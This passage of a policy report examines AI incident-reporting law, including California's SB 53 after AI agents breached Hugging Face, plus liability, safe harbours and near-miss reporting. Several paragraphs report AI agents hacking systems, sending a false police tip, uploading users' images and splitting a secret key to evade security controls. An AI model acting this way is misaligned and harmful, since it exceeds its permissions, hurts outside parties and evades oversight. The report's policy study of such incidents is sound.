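If the access had counted as a reportable incident, California would have required a report within 15 days of discovery. A report on 10 September would have met that deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed the Moran bill's seven-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline for any discovery date in August. But none of these deadlines would have helped Australia directly, because the reports go to state or federal officials in the United States. The agency running the portal would still have depended on OpenAI or an American official to pass on the news.

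### Did the law fail, or did it work as written?

SB 53 may have worked as intended in these cases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the limit to actual harm among the concessions to the bill's opponents. On this reading, the state wanted reports of disasters and left break-ins to existing hacking laws. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

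Companies came forward without a legal duty to do so. OpenAI explained its role within five days of Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar cases, and Meta disclosed its own incident. Anthropic itself later reported its model's visa applications to the government, as Hoefer notes. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the breach even though nobody had filed an incident report.

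The other reading is that the law failed at its main purpose, informing the state about dangerous behaviour by frontier models. The same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis that lists the concessions describes the purpose of the reports as tracking "severe or high-risk events". The Hugging Face breach was high-risk in almost any ordinary sense. Arnold and Llerena add that it often takes an investigation to find out whether a model deceived anyone or showed a higher risk. If a law makes these findings a condition for reporting, the company must reach them before the state can start its own inquiry.

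The narrow scope matters because other laws cover the rest poorly. Merken and Scarcella describe the main ones.

- The SEC's disclosure rule did not apply to OpenAI, which was still a private company in July.
- Data-breach laws would mainly concern the company that held the data, which here was Hugging Face, and would not require OpenAI to explain what its agents had done.
- Prosecutors could use fraud and hacking laws if a company recklessly or knowingly let its system commit a crime. Those laws punish the conduct but do not require the company to report it.

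Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness, because it often depends on someone else going public first. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI did, and Anthropic searched its logs only after OpenAI's announcement. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover it.

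A company that discloses voluntarily can also decide what to leave out. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated the breach. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and got little.

SB 53 operated as written, so the state was probably right about most of the triggers. The problem is the assumption that other laws and company goodwill would supply the information that the reporting duty left out. They supplied a good deal about the attack on Hugging Face, a technology company that noticed the attack and published what it found. They did much worse on the German website and the Medicare portal.

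A report under SB 53 would not have closed this gap by itself, because OpenAI's public statement in July already contained more than the four facts the state's form requires. A broader trigger would have helped most with incidents that nobody had made public, where the state would have learned something new from even a short form.

### OpenAI's request and California's response

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's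 development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

The definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but few other incidents. It would leave out the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not need to defeat any security to send it. It might also leave out the hijacking of the German website, if the site held nothing confidential.

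Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a passage from OpenAI's post that also asks for a duty to monitor, which is different from a duty to report. Monitoring would make a reporting duty more useful because companies would discover more incidents. But a legislature could adopt the quoted request in full without making the next such breach reportable.

Several outlets may have overstated the change when they presented the request as a reversal by a company that had fought SB 53. Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill at issue was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 did not name SB 53. The article calls the request a change of emphasis. That seems fair for the letter, but OpenAI plainly wanted lighter state rules in 2025 than it requested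 a year later.

The request left legislators only ten days to write an amendment and pass it through both houses before the 2026 session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). By the end of September, Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* lists chatbots and AI auditing among the areas covered, but not incident reports from frontier developers.

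California therefore appears not to have amended SB 53's reporting duty since the breach. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into a bill. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house agreed to treat it as urgent.

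## Objections to making reports compulsory

Companies and some policy analysts object that compulsory reports cost too much for what can be learned from them, invite lawsuits, put secrets at risk and multiply paperwork across the states. A legislature that takes up California's recommendations will face the same objections. Shortening the list of reportable events would address some of them much better than others.

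### Burden and useless data

Adam Thierer told Bloomberg Government that if the requirements for a national database were too broad, they would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and lead to unnecessary data collection. He thinks people propose such rules with good intentions, but the rules may not produce information that is "all that useful".

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in a May 2026 brief that a broad definition of an incident produces so many reports that officials may miss the serious ones. It also argues that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody can compare their reports. A reporting duty would bind the Forum's members, who would obviously prefer a narrow one, but Wei and Heim's study of other industries reached the same conclusion.

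Some of OpenAI's recent disclosures show the problem on a small scale. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, the company disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. In a separate case, an agent trying to obtain another team's work published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, splitting it into pieces to evade security controls. An official looking for signs of loss of control would want to read about the key first, but if companies had to report every unauthorised upload, that report would arrive among dozens of less relevant ones.

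On the other hand, an official could read 54 reports in a day or two. Regulators and safety agencies in other fields handle far more. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system has received an average of about 40,000 reports a year, and Wei and Heim note that it regularly produces feedback on hazards. The comparison makes compulsory reporting look a little better than it should, because pilots who volunteer a report usually want someone to learn from it, whereas a company's compliance staff may only want to meet the deadline.

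Thierer would prefer to focus on critical incidents "involving very specific capabilities". This sounds like The Future Society's proposal, but the two could differ a good deal in practice. The Future Society's list includes outcomes, such as deaths and infrastructure disruption, that an AI system can cause without any special capability. Taken literally, Thierer's test would include help with making a nerve agent, but it would leave out a regional blackout caused by an AI agent that misread a faulty sensor, and probably also a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. He was speaking to a reporter, so the phrase may not reflect a settled view.

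### The cyber reporting law as a test

The best American test of the objection that compulsory reporting is too burdensome is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments. More than four and a half years later, no company had yet been required to file a report under it.

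The law left most of the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which published a proposed rule in April 2024. CISA estimated the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It would apply to any organisation in those sectors above the federal small-business size limit, and to some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) called it the broadest cyber reporting mandate the federal government had ever proposed. About 72,000 of the organisations were defence contractors and subcontractors that already reported incidents to the Department of Defense.

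Many commenters asked CISA to reduce the scope and burden of its proposed cyber incident reporting rule, define key terms more clearly and fit the rule better with other federal reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2026). CISA then missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still going on six weeks later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the final terms were not public. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

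This record supports Thierer's warning about breadth, but industry complaints did not cause all of the delay. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reports that a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, postponed public meetings on the rule. Companies have not started sending compulsory cyber reports, so the record can't show whether those reports would be useless.

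CIRCIA is broad mainly because it binds so many organisations. It covers a fairly limited set of events, since an incident must be "substantial", which means something like a serious loss of data, a major disruption of operations or a serious effect on safety. California's SB 53 binds only frontier developers, of which there are probably a handful. The objection that slowed CIRCIA therefore has little force against a duty like California's, but it would return if a legislature extended the duty to every business that uses a chatbot.

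The delay also shows a drawback of leaving definitions to an agency. California's reporting duty began three months after the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, because the statute defined the triggers and deadlines. The Moran bill would leave much more to the Commerce Department, including which models to cover, and would give companies another chance to contest each definition.

Much of the work of complying with a reporting duty is deciding whether an event qualifies, so a shorter list of reportable events does not always mean less work. A duty to report every theft of model weights covers more events than SB 53 does, but a company can apply it in minutes. SB 53's deception trigger covers very few events, yet a company may need weeks of technical and legal analysis to decide whether an altered log demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Legislators who narrow a duty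 by adding conditions may reduce the number of reports but increase the work each decision takes.

The Forum also worries that a short deadline will produce unreliable reports if the law expects a company to have found the root cause before it reports. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its reporting form is short and can be amended.

Narrowing the scope therefore answers most of the burden objection, provided that legislators bind few companies and write triggers that are easy to apply.

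### How a report becomes evidence

The objection about lawsuits is harder to answer. A report records what a company knew and when, which can be the most important question in a lawsuit.

Suppose a developer reports in March that a user killed himself after its chatbot had encouraged his despair for months. In June another user dies in much the same way, and her family sues. During discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, the family's lawyers ask for the March report. They use it to argue that the company had known about the danger for three months and had not changed the product. Without the report, they would have to show this from emails, logs and testimony.

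The more useful a report is for safety, the more it may help the company's opponents in court. Hoefer writes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. A regulator or prosecutor could also use all of this.

Companies have had more reason to worry about liability since the spring of 2026. In March a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other cases pending, according to McGregor. He also mentions a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Courts had started to treat software as a product that can be defective, which the technology industry had long resisted.

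Another difficulty is that SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the reasons an incident qualifies, according to the text in Counsel Stack. Loss of control qualifies only by "causing death or bodily injury", so a developer that reports under this trigger has to state in writing that its model caused the harm. Causation is often the hardest thing for a victim's family to prove. New York's standard of reasonable belief makes it easier to report without conceding causation. A legislature could go further and provide that a report is not an admission.

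Evidence from other fields suggests that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and liability as main reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if plaintiffs could not obtain the reports through discovery. The survey measured what doctors said they would do, and individual doctors differ considerably from AI companies.

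A company under a legal duty to report can still search less thoroughly for incidents, write as little as possible or decide that an event did not qualify. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect plaintiffs to use them. A badly designed duty could leave investigators with less information than before. Legislators can require companies to preserve logs, as CISA's proposed rule would for two years after a cyber incident, but it is much harder to require them to investigate why a model failed and record what they find.

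### Does reporting protect a company?

Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argues that a well-designed reporting system would reduce the risk from lawsuits. In court, a company has to show that it acted reasonably. She told Bloomberg Government that a company has "documented evidence of due diligence" if it took part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from incidents others reported and improved its product.

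This argument is convincing for a company that fixes its problems promptly. If the developer in the example had changed its chatbot in April, the March report would help show that it took the first death seriously. But if it had done nothing until June, the same report would be among the most damaging documents in the case against it. The argument also works better for voluntary reports, because a company can't claim unusual care for filing a report that the law requires.

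A shared database could even create new liability. Once a company can read about failures at its competitors, a plaintiff can argue that it should have checked its own models for the same fault. That may improve safety by giving companies a reason to read the database and act on it, but a company lawyer would not consider it legal protection.

A stronger reply is that a grave incident will often lead to a lawsuit whether or not anyone reports it. A family knows that someone has died, may find the conversations on his phone, and can then demand the company's logs. A four-item form adds fairly little to that. After the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta also needed no incident report to subpoena OpenAI, as ITWeb notes, and he said that developers that fail to prevent such attacks "can and should be held legally accountable".

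The reply is weaker when the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. If an agent's error shut down a hospital system, patients might blame the hospital and never think of the developer. A report that reached their lawyers would then lead to a lawsuit that they would not otherwise have brought, which is a drawback of reporting for the developer but a benefit for the patients.

Narrowing the scope of mandatory reporting does little to reduce the risk of litigation, because few people would sue over the trivial incidents it excludes, and the deaths and disasters that remain carry the greatest liability. Thierer thought a reporting proposal that opened the way to lawsuits would be unlikely to become law. To answer this objection, a legislature has to change the legal effect of a report.

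### What a safe harbour would have to cover

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the company that files it, or to do so only within limits. Several proposals for AI include one. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, suggests protecting developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith, for firms that disclose near misses.

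These phrases could mean different things. Liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme might include only claims that the report itself creates, such as a customer's complaint that the developer broke a confidentiality agreement. It might also include the use of the report as evidence, or liability for the incident. The table sets out three levels of protection and who would lose out under each.

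| What the law protects | What it does for the company | What it costs victims |
|---|---|---|
| The report itself, which plaintiffs could not obtain or use in court | Lets the company describe the incident frankly to the government | They lose a useful summary but can still demand logs, emails and testimony |
| The report and the internal investigation behind it | Lets engineers write down causes without worrying about a trial | They may lose the best explanation of what went wrong |
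| Liability for the incident | Removes most of the reason to hide it | They get no compensation from the developer |

Protecting only the report is the easiest option to justify, because it keeps the new document out of court without removing any evidence that would have existed anyway. The law would need to say that existing records stay available, because otherwise a company could attach thousands of old emails to its report and claim that they had become confidential.

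The arguments for and against protecting the internal investigation are more evenly balanced. Protection would address the problem McGregor describes, in which companies avoid writing down causes, but a company could label every embarrassing discussion part of the investigation. Immunity for the incident itself is very hard to defend when someone has died, since the family would lose its claim because the company had filed a report the law already required.

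A safe harbour also has to bind governments, or a frank report could lead to a fine. SB 53's reporting section does not limit how a court or regulator may use a report. The protection would need exceptions for reports that are late, knowingly false or evidence of a serious crime. IAPS's summary pairs its safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would make it harder for a company to gain protection by submitting a misleading account.

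European aviation shows that the law can require people to report incidents and still protect them when they do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how EU rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports, require the removal of identifying details and apply a "just culture", which broadly means that people are not punished for honest mistakes. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. But this model mainly protects pilots, controllers and other staff, while AI companies mainly fear lawsuits from people their products have hurt.

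Protection does not guarantee that companies will take part, either. American railways set up a confidential reporting scheme modelled on NASA's aviation system and also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. This suggests that a safe harbour works better alongside a legal duty to report than in place of one.

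*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened, finds that reporting systems may work better for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or when they come with safe harbours or other incentives. This suggests that reports need protection most when companies and regulators have different interests. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the developer is also a victim and may want official help, but its interests are much further from the government's if its chatbot contributes to a user's death.

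A safe harbour for near misses does almost no harm to victims' interests, because nobody was hurt. Companies would most value the same protection for deaths, but that is also where it would harm victims' interests most. A duty limited to the gravest harms therefore needs a safe harbour more than a broad duty does, but legislators have fewer ways to provide one without harming victims' interests.

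### Secrets and security

Companies can also object that a government file of model failures would be dangerous to keep. A full report on a jailbreak would include the wording that got past the safeguards, and if a model had helped someone with a pathogen, the report might include some of that help. A hostile government that copied the file would learn which attacks worked against several leading models.

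The danger from disclosing a flaw can last longer with AI than with ordinary software. When someone reports a flaw in a web browser, the maker can usually fix it before publishing the details. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model. A trick that a company has blocked may therefore still work in a slightly different form.

Incident reports could give rivals commercially sensitive information. A report of an incident during internal testing could reveal that a company has an unreleased model, what the model can do and how the company trains it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that concern about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Companies may also face legal obstacles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can stop companies from keeping certain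 logs or sharing them with outside investigators.

The companies' own practice makes the objection about rivals look weaker. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum says this has already led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives no details. Competitors can evidently exchange sensitive information when an agreement limits how they may use it. Unlike compulsory reporting, though, this agreement lets each company choose what to share, and none of it goes automatically to a public agency.

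A compulsory duty could also interfere with these exchanges. As the Forum warns, companies would probably share less if telling a competitor about a jailbreak started a legal deadline. SB 53 creates little risk of this because a jailbreak that hurts nobody is seldom reportable. A much broader duty would need an exception for information received through a sharing agreement.

California answers the secrecy objection partly by exempting reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors can't demand copies. Before sending a report to another part of government, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The state's annual summary must leave out anything that would compromise these. The form requires so little detail that a careful company could complete it without giving an attacker much help.

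Under the law, only staff who need to know may see reports "related to internal use of frontier models". But that rule appears in the part about risk summaries, and it is unclear whether it also covers reports of incidents during internal use. No similar rule clearly applies to other incident reports. A legislature that asked for more detailed reports would have to protect them better.

Keeping reports secret reduces public scrutiny. Suppose California receives one report in a year. The state can publish an anonymous summary, but with so few frontier developers, readers might guess which company was involved. If the state removes enough detail to prevent that, readers will learn almost nothing from the summary. Researchers then can't study the incident, customers can't avoid the product, and voters can't judge whether officials responded well.

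Two papers suggest ways to reduce the loss. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests releasing different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers and to courts. Public reports would replace descriptions with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a fair number of cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends partial release of incident data or regular reports on trends. These methods suit a system that receives hundreds of reports, but under a short list of reportable incidents like California's, most categories would contain one case or none.

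Narrowing the scope only partly answers the secrecy objection. A smaller set of reports is easier to guard, but those reports are more sensitive, and it is harder to publish anything useful from them without identifying the company.

### Different rules in different states

American companies reasonably fear duplicate reporting because they have seen it in cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a federal count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of which duplicate one another. If every state wrote its own rules for AI incidents, a developer's staff might spend the first days of an emergency comparing definitions and filling in forms instead of stopping the AI agent.

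SB 53 partly addresses this fear by letting an approved federal standard replace its own reporting rules. According to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, the standard must be equivalent to the state's rules and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services must withdraw its approval if the standard no longer meets both conditions, and a developer can choose to return to the state's rules. A developer that opts for the federal standard but fails to meet it violates California law.

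A company that chose to follow voluntary federal guidance could become bound by it. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty from a large developer for ignoring that guidance, even though no federal agency had the power to enforce it.

So far, California has had little to accept. CIRCIA would probably fail both conditions, because it is meant to inform the government about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and mostly requires reports from the victims. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the duty to report would fall first on the power company under CIRCIA, but on the developer under SB 53. The practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026 are closer in subject, but they are voluntary and their definition of a control incident excludes the theft of weights by human hackers. The Moran bill has a shorter deadline and a longer list, so it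 would probably qualify for the models that the Commerce Department designated.

California's approach gives companies less certainty than a federal law overriding state laws would, because the office may accept a federal standard but doesn't have to. CIRCIA's rule will probably do something similar between federal agencies by excusing companies that already report to an agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

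A shorter list of events does not solve this problem by itself, because two short lists can differ as much as two long ones. The problem is small now mainly because New York and Illinois copied California's definition, but it could grow if the three states respond to the incidents of 2026 by adding different events.

Even then, a developer could obey all three laws. When states regulate products, one may require a feature that another forbids, but a report to New York doesn't stop a company from reporting to California. The extra burden is staff time, and states could cut most of it by accepting the same form.

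## The objection that serious harms alone teach too little

Some critics argue that a duty to report only serious harms would produce too few reports. Deaths and blackouts caused by AI are rare, so a government may receive only a handful of reports a year, or none. The reports would also come late, because officials would hear of a fault only after it had hurt someone.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system suggests drug doses. In one year it proposes a tenfold overdose 40 times, and a pharmacist corrects it each time. The next time, a tired pharmacist misses the error and the patient dies. A law that requires reports only after serious harm would produce one report, after the death. A law that covered near misses could produce 40 reports before the death, but they would save the patient only if someone read them, saw the pattern and made the developer fix the system.

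Much of the evidence for this view comes from Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They conclude that compulsory reports may not be enough to learn from, because severe harm is rare and near misses can teach people a great deal. They chose industries with robust reporting systems and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their study is a good guide to how such systems work but can't show how much the systems improved safety.

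### How common are near misses?

Wei and Heim cite a hospital study as finding that fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm, 18 percent caused minor harm and 82 percent caused none. The last two figures don't match the study. *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,290 reports about MRI scans at a single hospital over six and a half years. About 75 percent involved no harm and 24 percent minor or temporary harm. Ten reports, or 0.8 percent, involved death or major harm. The correct figures still support the claim that grave harm is rare among reported incidents.

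The harmless reports may not all have been useful warnings. Applied Radiology's *Improving quality* gives examples from the study's largest category, problems with test orders. Staff reported scans planned for the wrong time and patients whom nobody had asked about metal in their bodies. Each counts as one report, though a badly timed scan is usually an inconvenience, while failing to ask about metal could kill someone because an MRI scanner is a very strong magnet.

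The shares of harmless and serious incidents also vary a lot between hospitals. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* counts 37 serious events among 27,315 reports about patients, or 0.14 percent. In two Estonian hospitals, according to *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals*, about 40 percent of reports involved no harm, and 2.3 percent involved severe harm or death. At the South African hospital in *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*, 72.5 percent of the reported incidents were harmful. These differences probably depend on what people bother to report as well as on how safe the hospitals are, so it is hard to predict what share of reported AI incidents would be harmless.

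Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. The estimate comes from Wald and Shojania's *Incident Reporting*, a 2001 review of hospital practice, which gives a range of 3 to 300. If AI systems caused ten serious accidents a year, that range would imply 30 to 3,000 near misses. One official could read the reports at the low end, but the high end might need a small office. The range supports the claim that near misses outnumber accidents, but it is too wide to help an AI agency plan for the number of reports it would receive.

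Within this range, Wald and Shojania distinguish a near miss, in which somebody catches the error before it reaches the patient, from a "no harm event", in which the error reaches the patient but by luck does no harm. The Moran bill uses "near miss" in almost the opposite sense, for serious events that only luck prevented. If a law can include only one of the two kinds, the lucky escapes are the better choice, because they show that a safeguard failed or never existed. Errors that a safeguard caught are still worth studying, but they are less urgent and probably far more numerous.

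### Can a few reports teach enough?

In the 1990s the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began collecting reports of "sentinel events", mainly deaths and serious injuries. Wald and Shojania found that it had received only 1,152 reports in six years, three-quarters of them about deaths and none about near misses. At the time, NASA's confidential aviation reporting system was processing about 30,000 reports a year.

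A voluntary scheme for Australian anaesthetists accepted anonymous reports of near misses as well as harm, and its 90 hospitals and practices sent in more reports than the thousands of accredited American hospitals did over a similar period. Only 2 percent of the first 2,000 reports involved a death, but 90 percent identified a failure in the system around the anaesthetist. The wider scope may not explain the whole difference. Wald and Shojania point out that the Australian participants had chosen to join and that anaesthetists pay unusual attention to safety.

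The small American database was still useful. The Joint Commission used it to issue recommendations on problems such as surgery on the wrong part of the body and faulty infusion pumps. Wald and Shojania thought collecting reports nationally was particularly useful for very rare events, because no single hospital sees enough of them to find a pattern. AI disasters are also likely to be rare and spread across several companies.

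A bigger weakness was that the Joint Commission did not hear about most of the events it wanted reported. A comparison with New York's compulsory system suggested that the Commission's figures were too low by a factor of at least 20. Making reporting compulsory would address that problem more directly than adding to the list of reportable events.

The number of reports also matters less if someone investigates each one thoroughly. We might learn less from fifty short forms about agents that exceeded their permissions than from one investigation with full access to the model, its logs and the engineers who ran it. A short list of reportable events would make such investigations affordable. But investigators would not get the information any earlier, so near misses are more valuable as warnings than as a way to enlarge the sample.

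There is little proof that this reporting saves lives. Wald and Shojania found no study that had established a benefit for patients, and doubted that robust evidence would ever exist, because hospitals use the reports they collect so differently. Their review is 25 years old, and they accepted that reporting had helped other dangerous industries. Still, this evidence does not support a promise that doubling the number of AI reports would measurably reduce accidents.

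The same review suggests that a regulator can learn a lot by asking more people. In one study, doctors reported adverse events in interviews prompted by reminder emails, while the hospital ran its ordinary incident system. Of 168 events, only one appeared in both sets of reports. In another study, doctors reported more events when prompted daily, but the number dropped quickly once the prompting stopped. A law that takes reports only from developers could miss many incidents, even if its list of events were very long.

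### What aviation does, and what happened when railways copied it

In American aviation, airlines must report accidents to the FAA, but a pilot who nearly lands on an occupied runway can send a confidential report to NASA. NASA removes the details that would identify the pilot, and with certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report to punish him. NASA looks for hazards in the reports and warns the industry about them.

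Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which also has no regulatory power, investigates accidents separately. Companies have a reason to cooperate with it because they get access to what the investigators learn.

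Railways tried to copy the NASA system with much less success. In August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 railways were taking part, according to *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. FreightWaves reported that nine of the 23 were passenger railways and the other 14 were small or medium-sized freight companies. The scheme had started as a pilot in 2007, and 15 years later none of the largest freight railways had joined.

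That figure is now out of date. In February 2023 the Transportation Secretary wrote to the seven largest freight railways asking them to join, and all seven agreed within days, Vantuono reported in *AAR*. Participation has followed more slowly. Norfolk Southern's entry in January 2024 covered about 1,000 workers, while full participation by the large freight railways could benefit more than 100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) shows that the government was still assessing a large railway's pilot in July 2026.

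The railway figure therefore shows only that companies may ignore a voluntary scheme for many years, even one with good confidentiality, and that pressure from a senior official can change their minds quickly. A count of companies is also a poor guide to how many workers could report, because a passenger railway may employ far more people than a short freight line.

A pilot can report to NASA directly, but a railway worker can use the confidential scheme only if his employer has joined it. A voluntary scheme for AI should be like NASA's and accept reports directly from engineers and outside testers. It would have more trouble keeping them anonymous, because a pilot is one of many thousands but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A description of an unusual failure at one of them might identify the team responsible, if not the person.

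Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share data about their models, and AI incidents occur in many industries at once. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's programmes but hardly exist at AI companies. The FAA's close relationship with airlines encourages them to be open, but a similar relationship might give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

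Manufacturers file an estimated 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database for medical devices, which is good evidence that most information comes from companies when the law requires them to report. The estimate gives less support to limiting mandatory reporting to deaths and disasters, because manufacturers must report malfunctions too. It also doesn't measure how useful the reports were, so the remaining 10 percent may include problems that the manufacturers had missed.

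### GovAI's recommendations

In September, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published the most direct response to the incidents of 2026, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Kara makes seven recommendations for the rules in American states and the EU. The right-hand column lists a gap that each recommendation could address.

| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | California requires reports of only one kind of event that hurts nobody, a model deceiving its developer |
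| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The EU's duties apply mainly to models on the market |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The EU does not require one, and OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to particular agents | The victim of an attack may not know whose agent is responsible |
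| Specify which data developers must preserve | Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | SB 53's reporting section doesn't limit how courts and regulators may use a report |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely |

GovAI argues that the present rules have already failed to uncover incidents. The public learned about the 2026 incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the businesses that agents had broken into, even though several jurisdictions had reporting laws. The laws therefore missed important events, but a duty to report near misses might not have caught all of them either, because a company can report only what it notices. Anthropic found three break-ins only when it searched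 its old logs, which it could do because it had kept them. The recommendation on data may therefore matter as much as the one on near misses.

A legislature would also have to decide which harm an event nearly caused. If an agent breaks into a company's computers and nobody is injured, the break-in is a near miss under a law that counts only deaths and injuries, but the company would reasonably say it had actually been harmed. A rule that names the event, such as an agent's unauthorised access to an outsider's system, avoids this argument.

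Requiring companies to report near misses would go further than most industries do. Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting schemes tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree companies and workers should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. Some rules are stricter, such as those that require American nuclear plants to report failed safety equipment even if the equipment wasn't needed. A law could combine compulsory reporting with protection from punishment by fining a company for hiding a near miss but promising not to fine it for the near miss itself. GovAI's pilot safe harbour would be a chance to try this.

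The recommendation on independent investigations would probably be the most expensive per case, but it answers the objection about learning better than a longer list of reportable incidents would. A developer's own account may leave out its most embarrassing decision. A law would need a clear threshold for "sufficiently serious", or companies and officials would argue about every case while the evidence deteriorated.

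### Discrimination and privacy

A list of deaths, infrastructure failures and weapons threats leaves out harm to people's rights. Dixon and Frase mention biased systems used to predict reoffending, recognise faces, choose job applicants and allocate welfare. Such a system can damage thousands of lives without injuring anyone or causing a single event that makes the news.

Scale is part of the argument for including these harms. One faulty hiring model can reject the same kind of applicant at hundreds of firms, while a prejudiced manager affects only the people he interviews. The harm is also hard for its victims to see, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that the system turned down equally qualified women twice as often as men.

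Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim examined in other industries do not accept both safety and rights incidents. Wei and Heim suggest that this is partly because people, not machines, used to commit most rights violations, which is becoming less true as AI systems make more decisions on their own. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers both kinds of harm, while the state laws in California and New York concentrate on physical harm and catastrophes.

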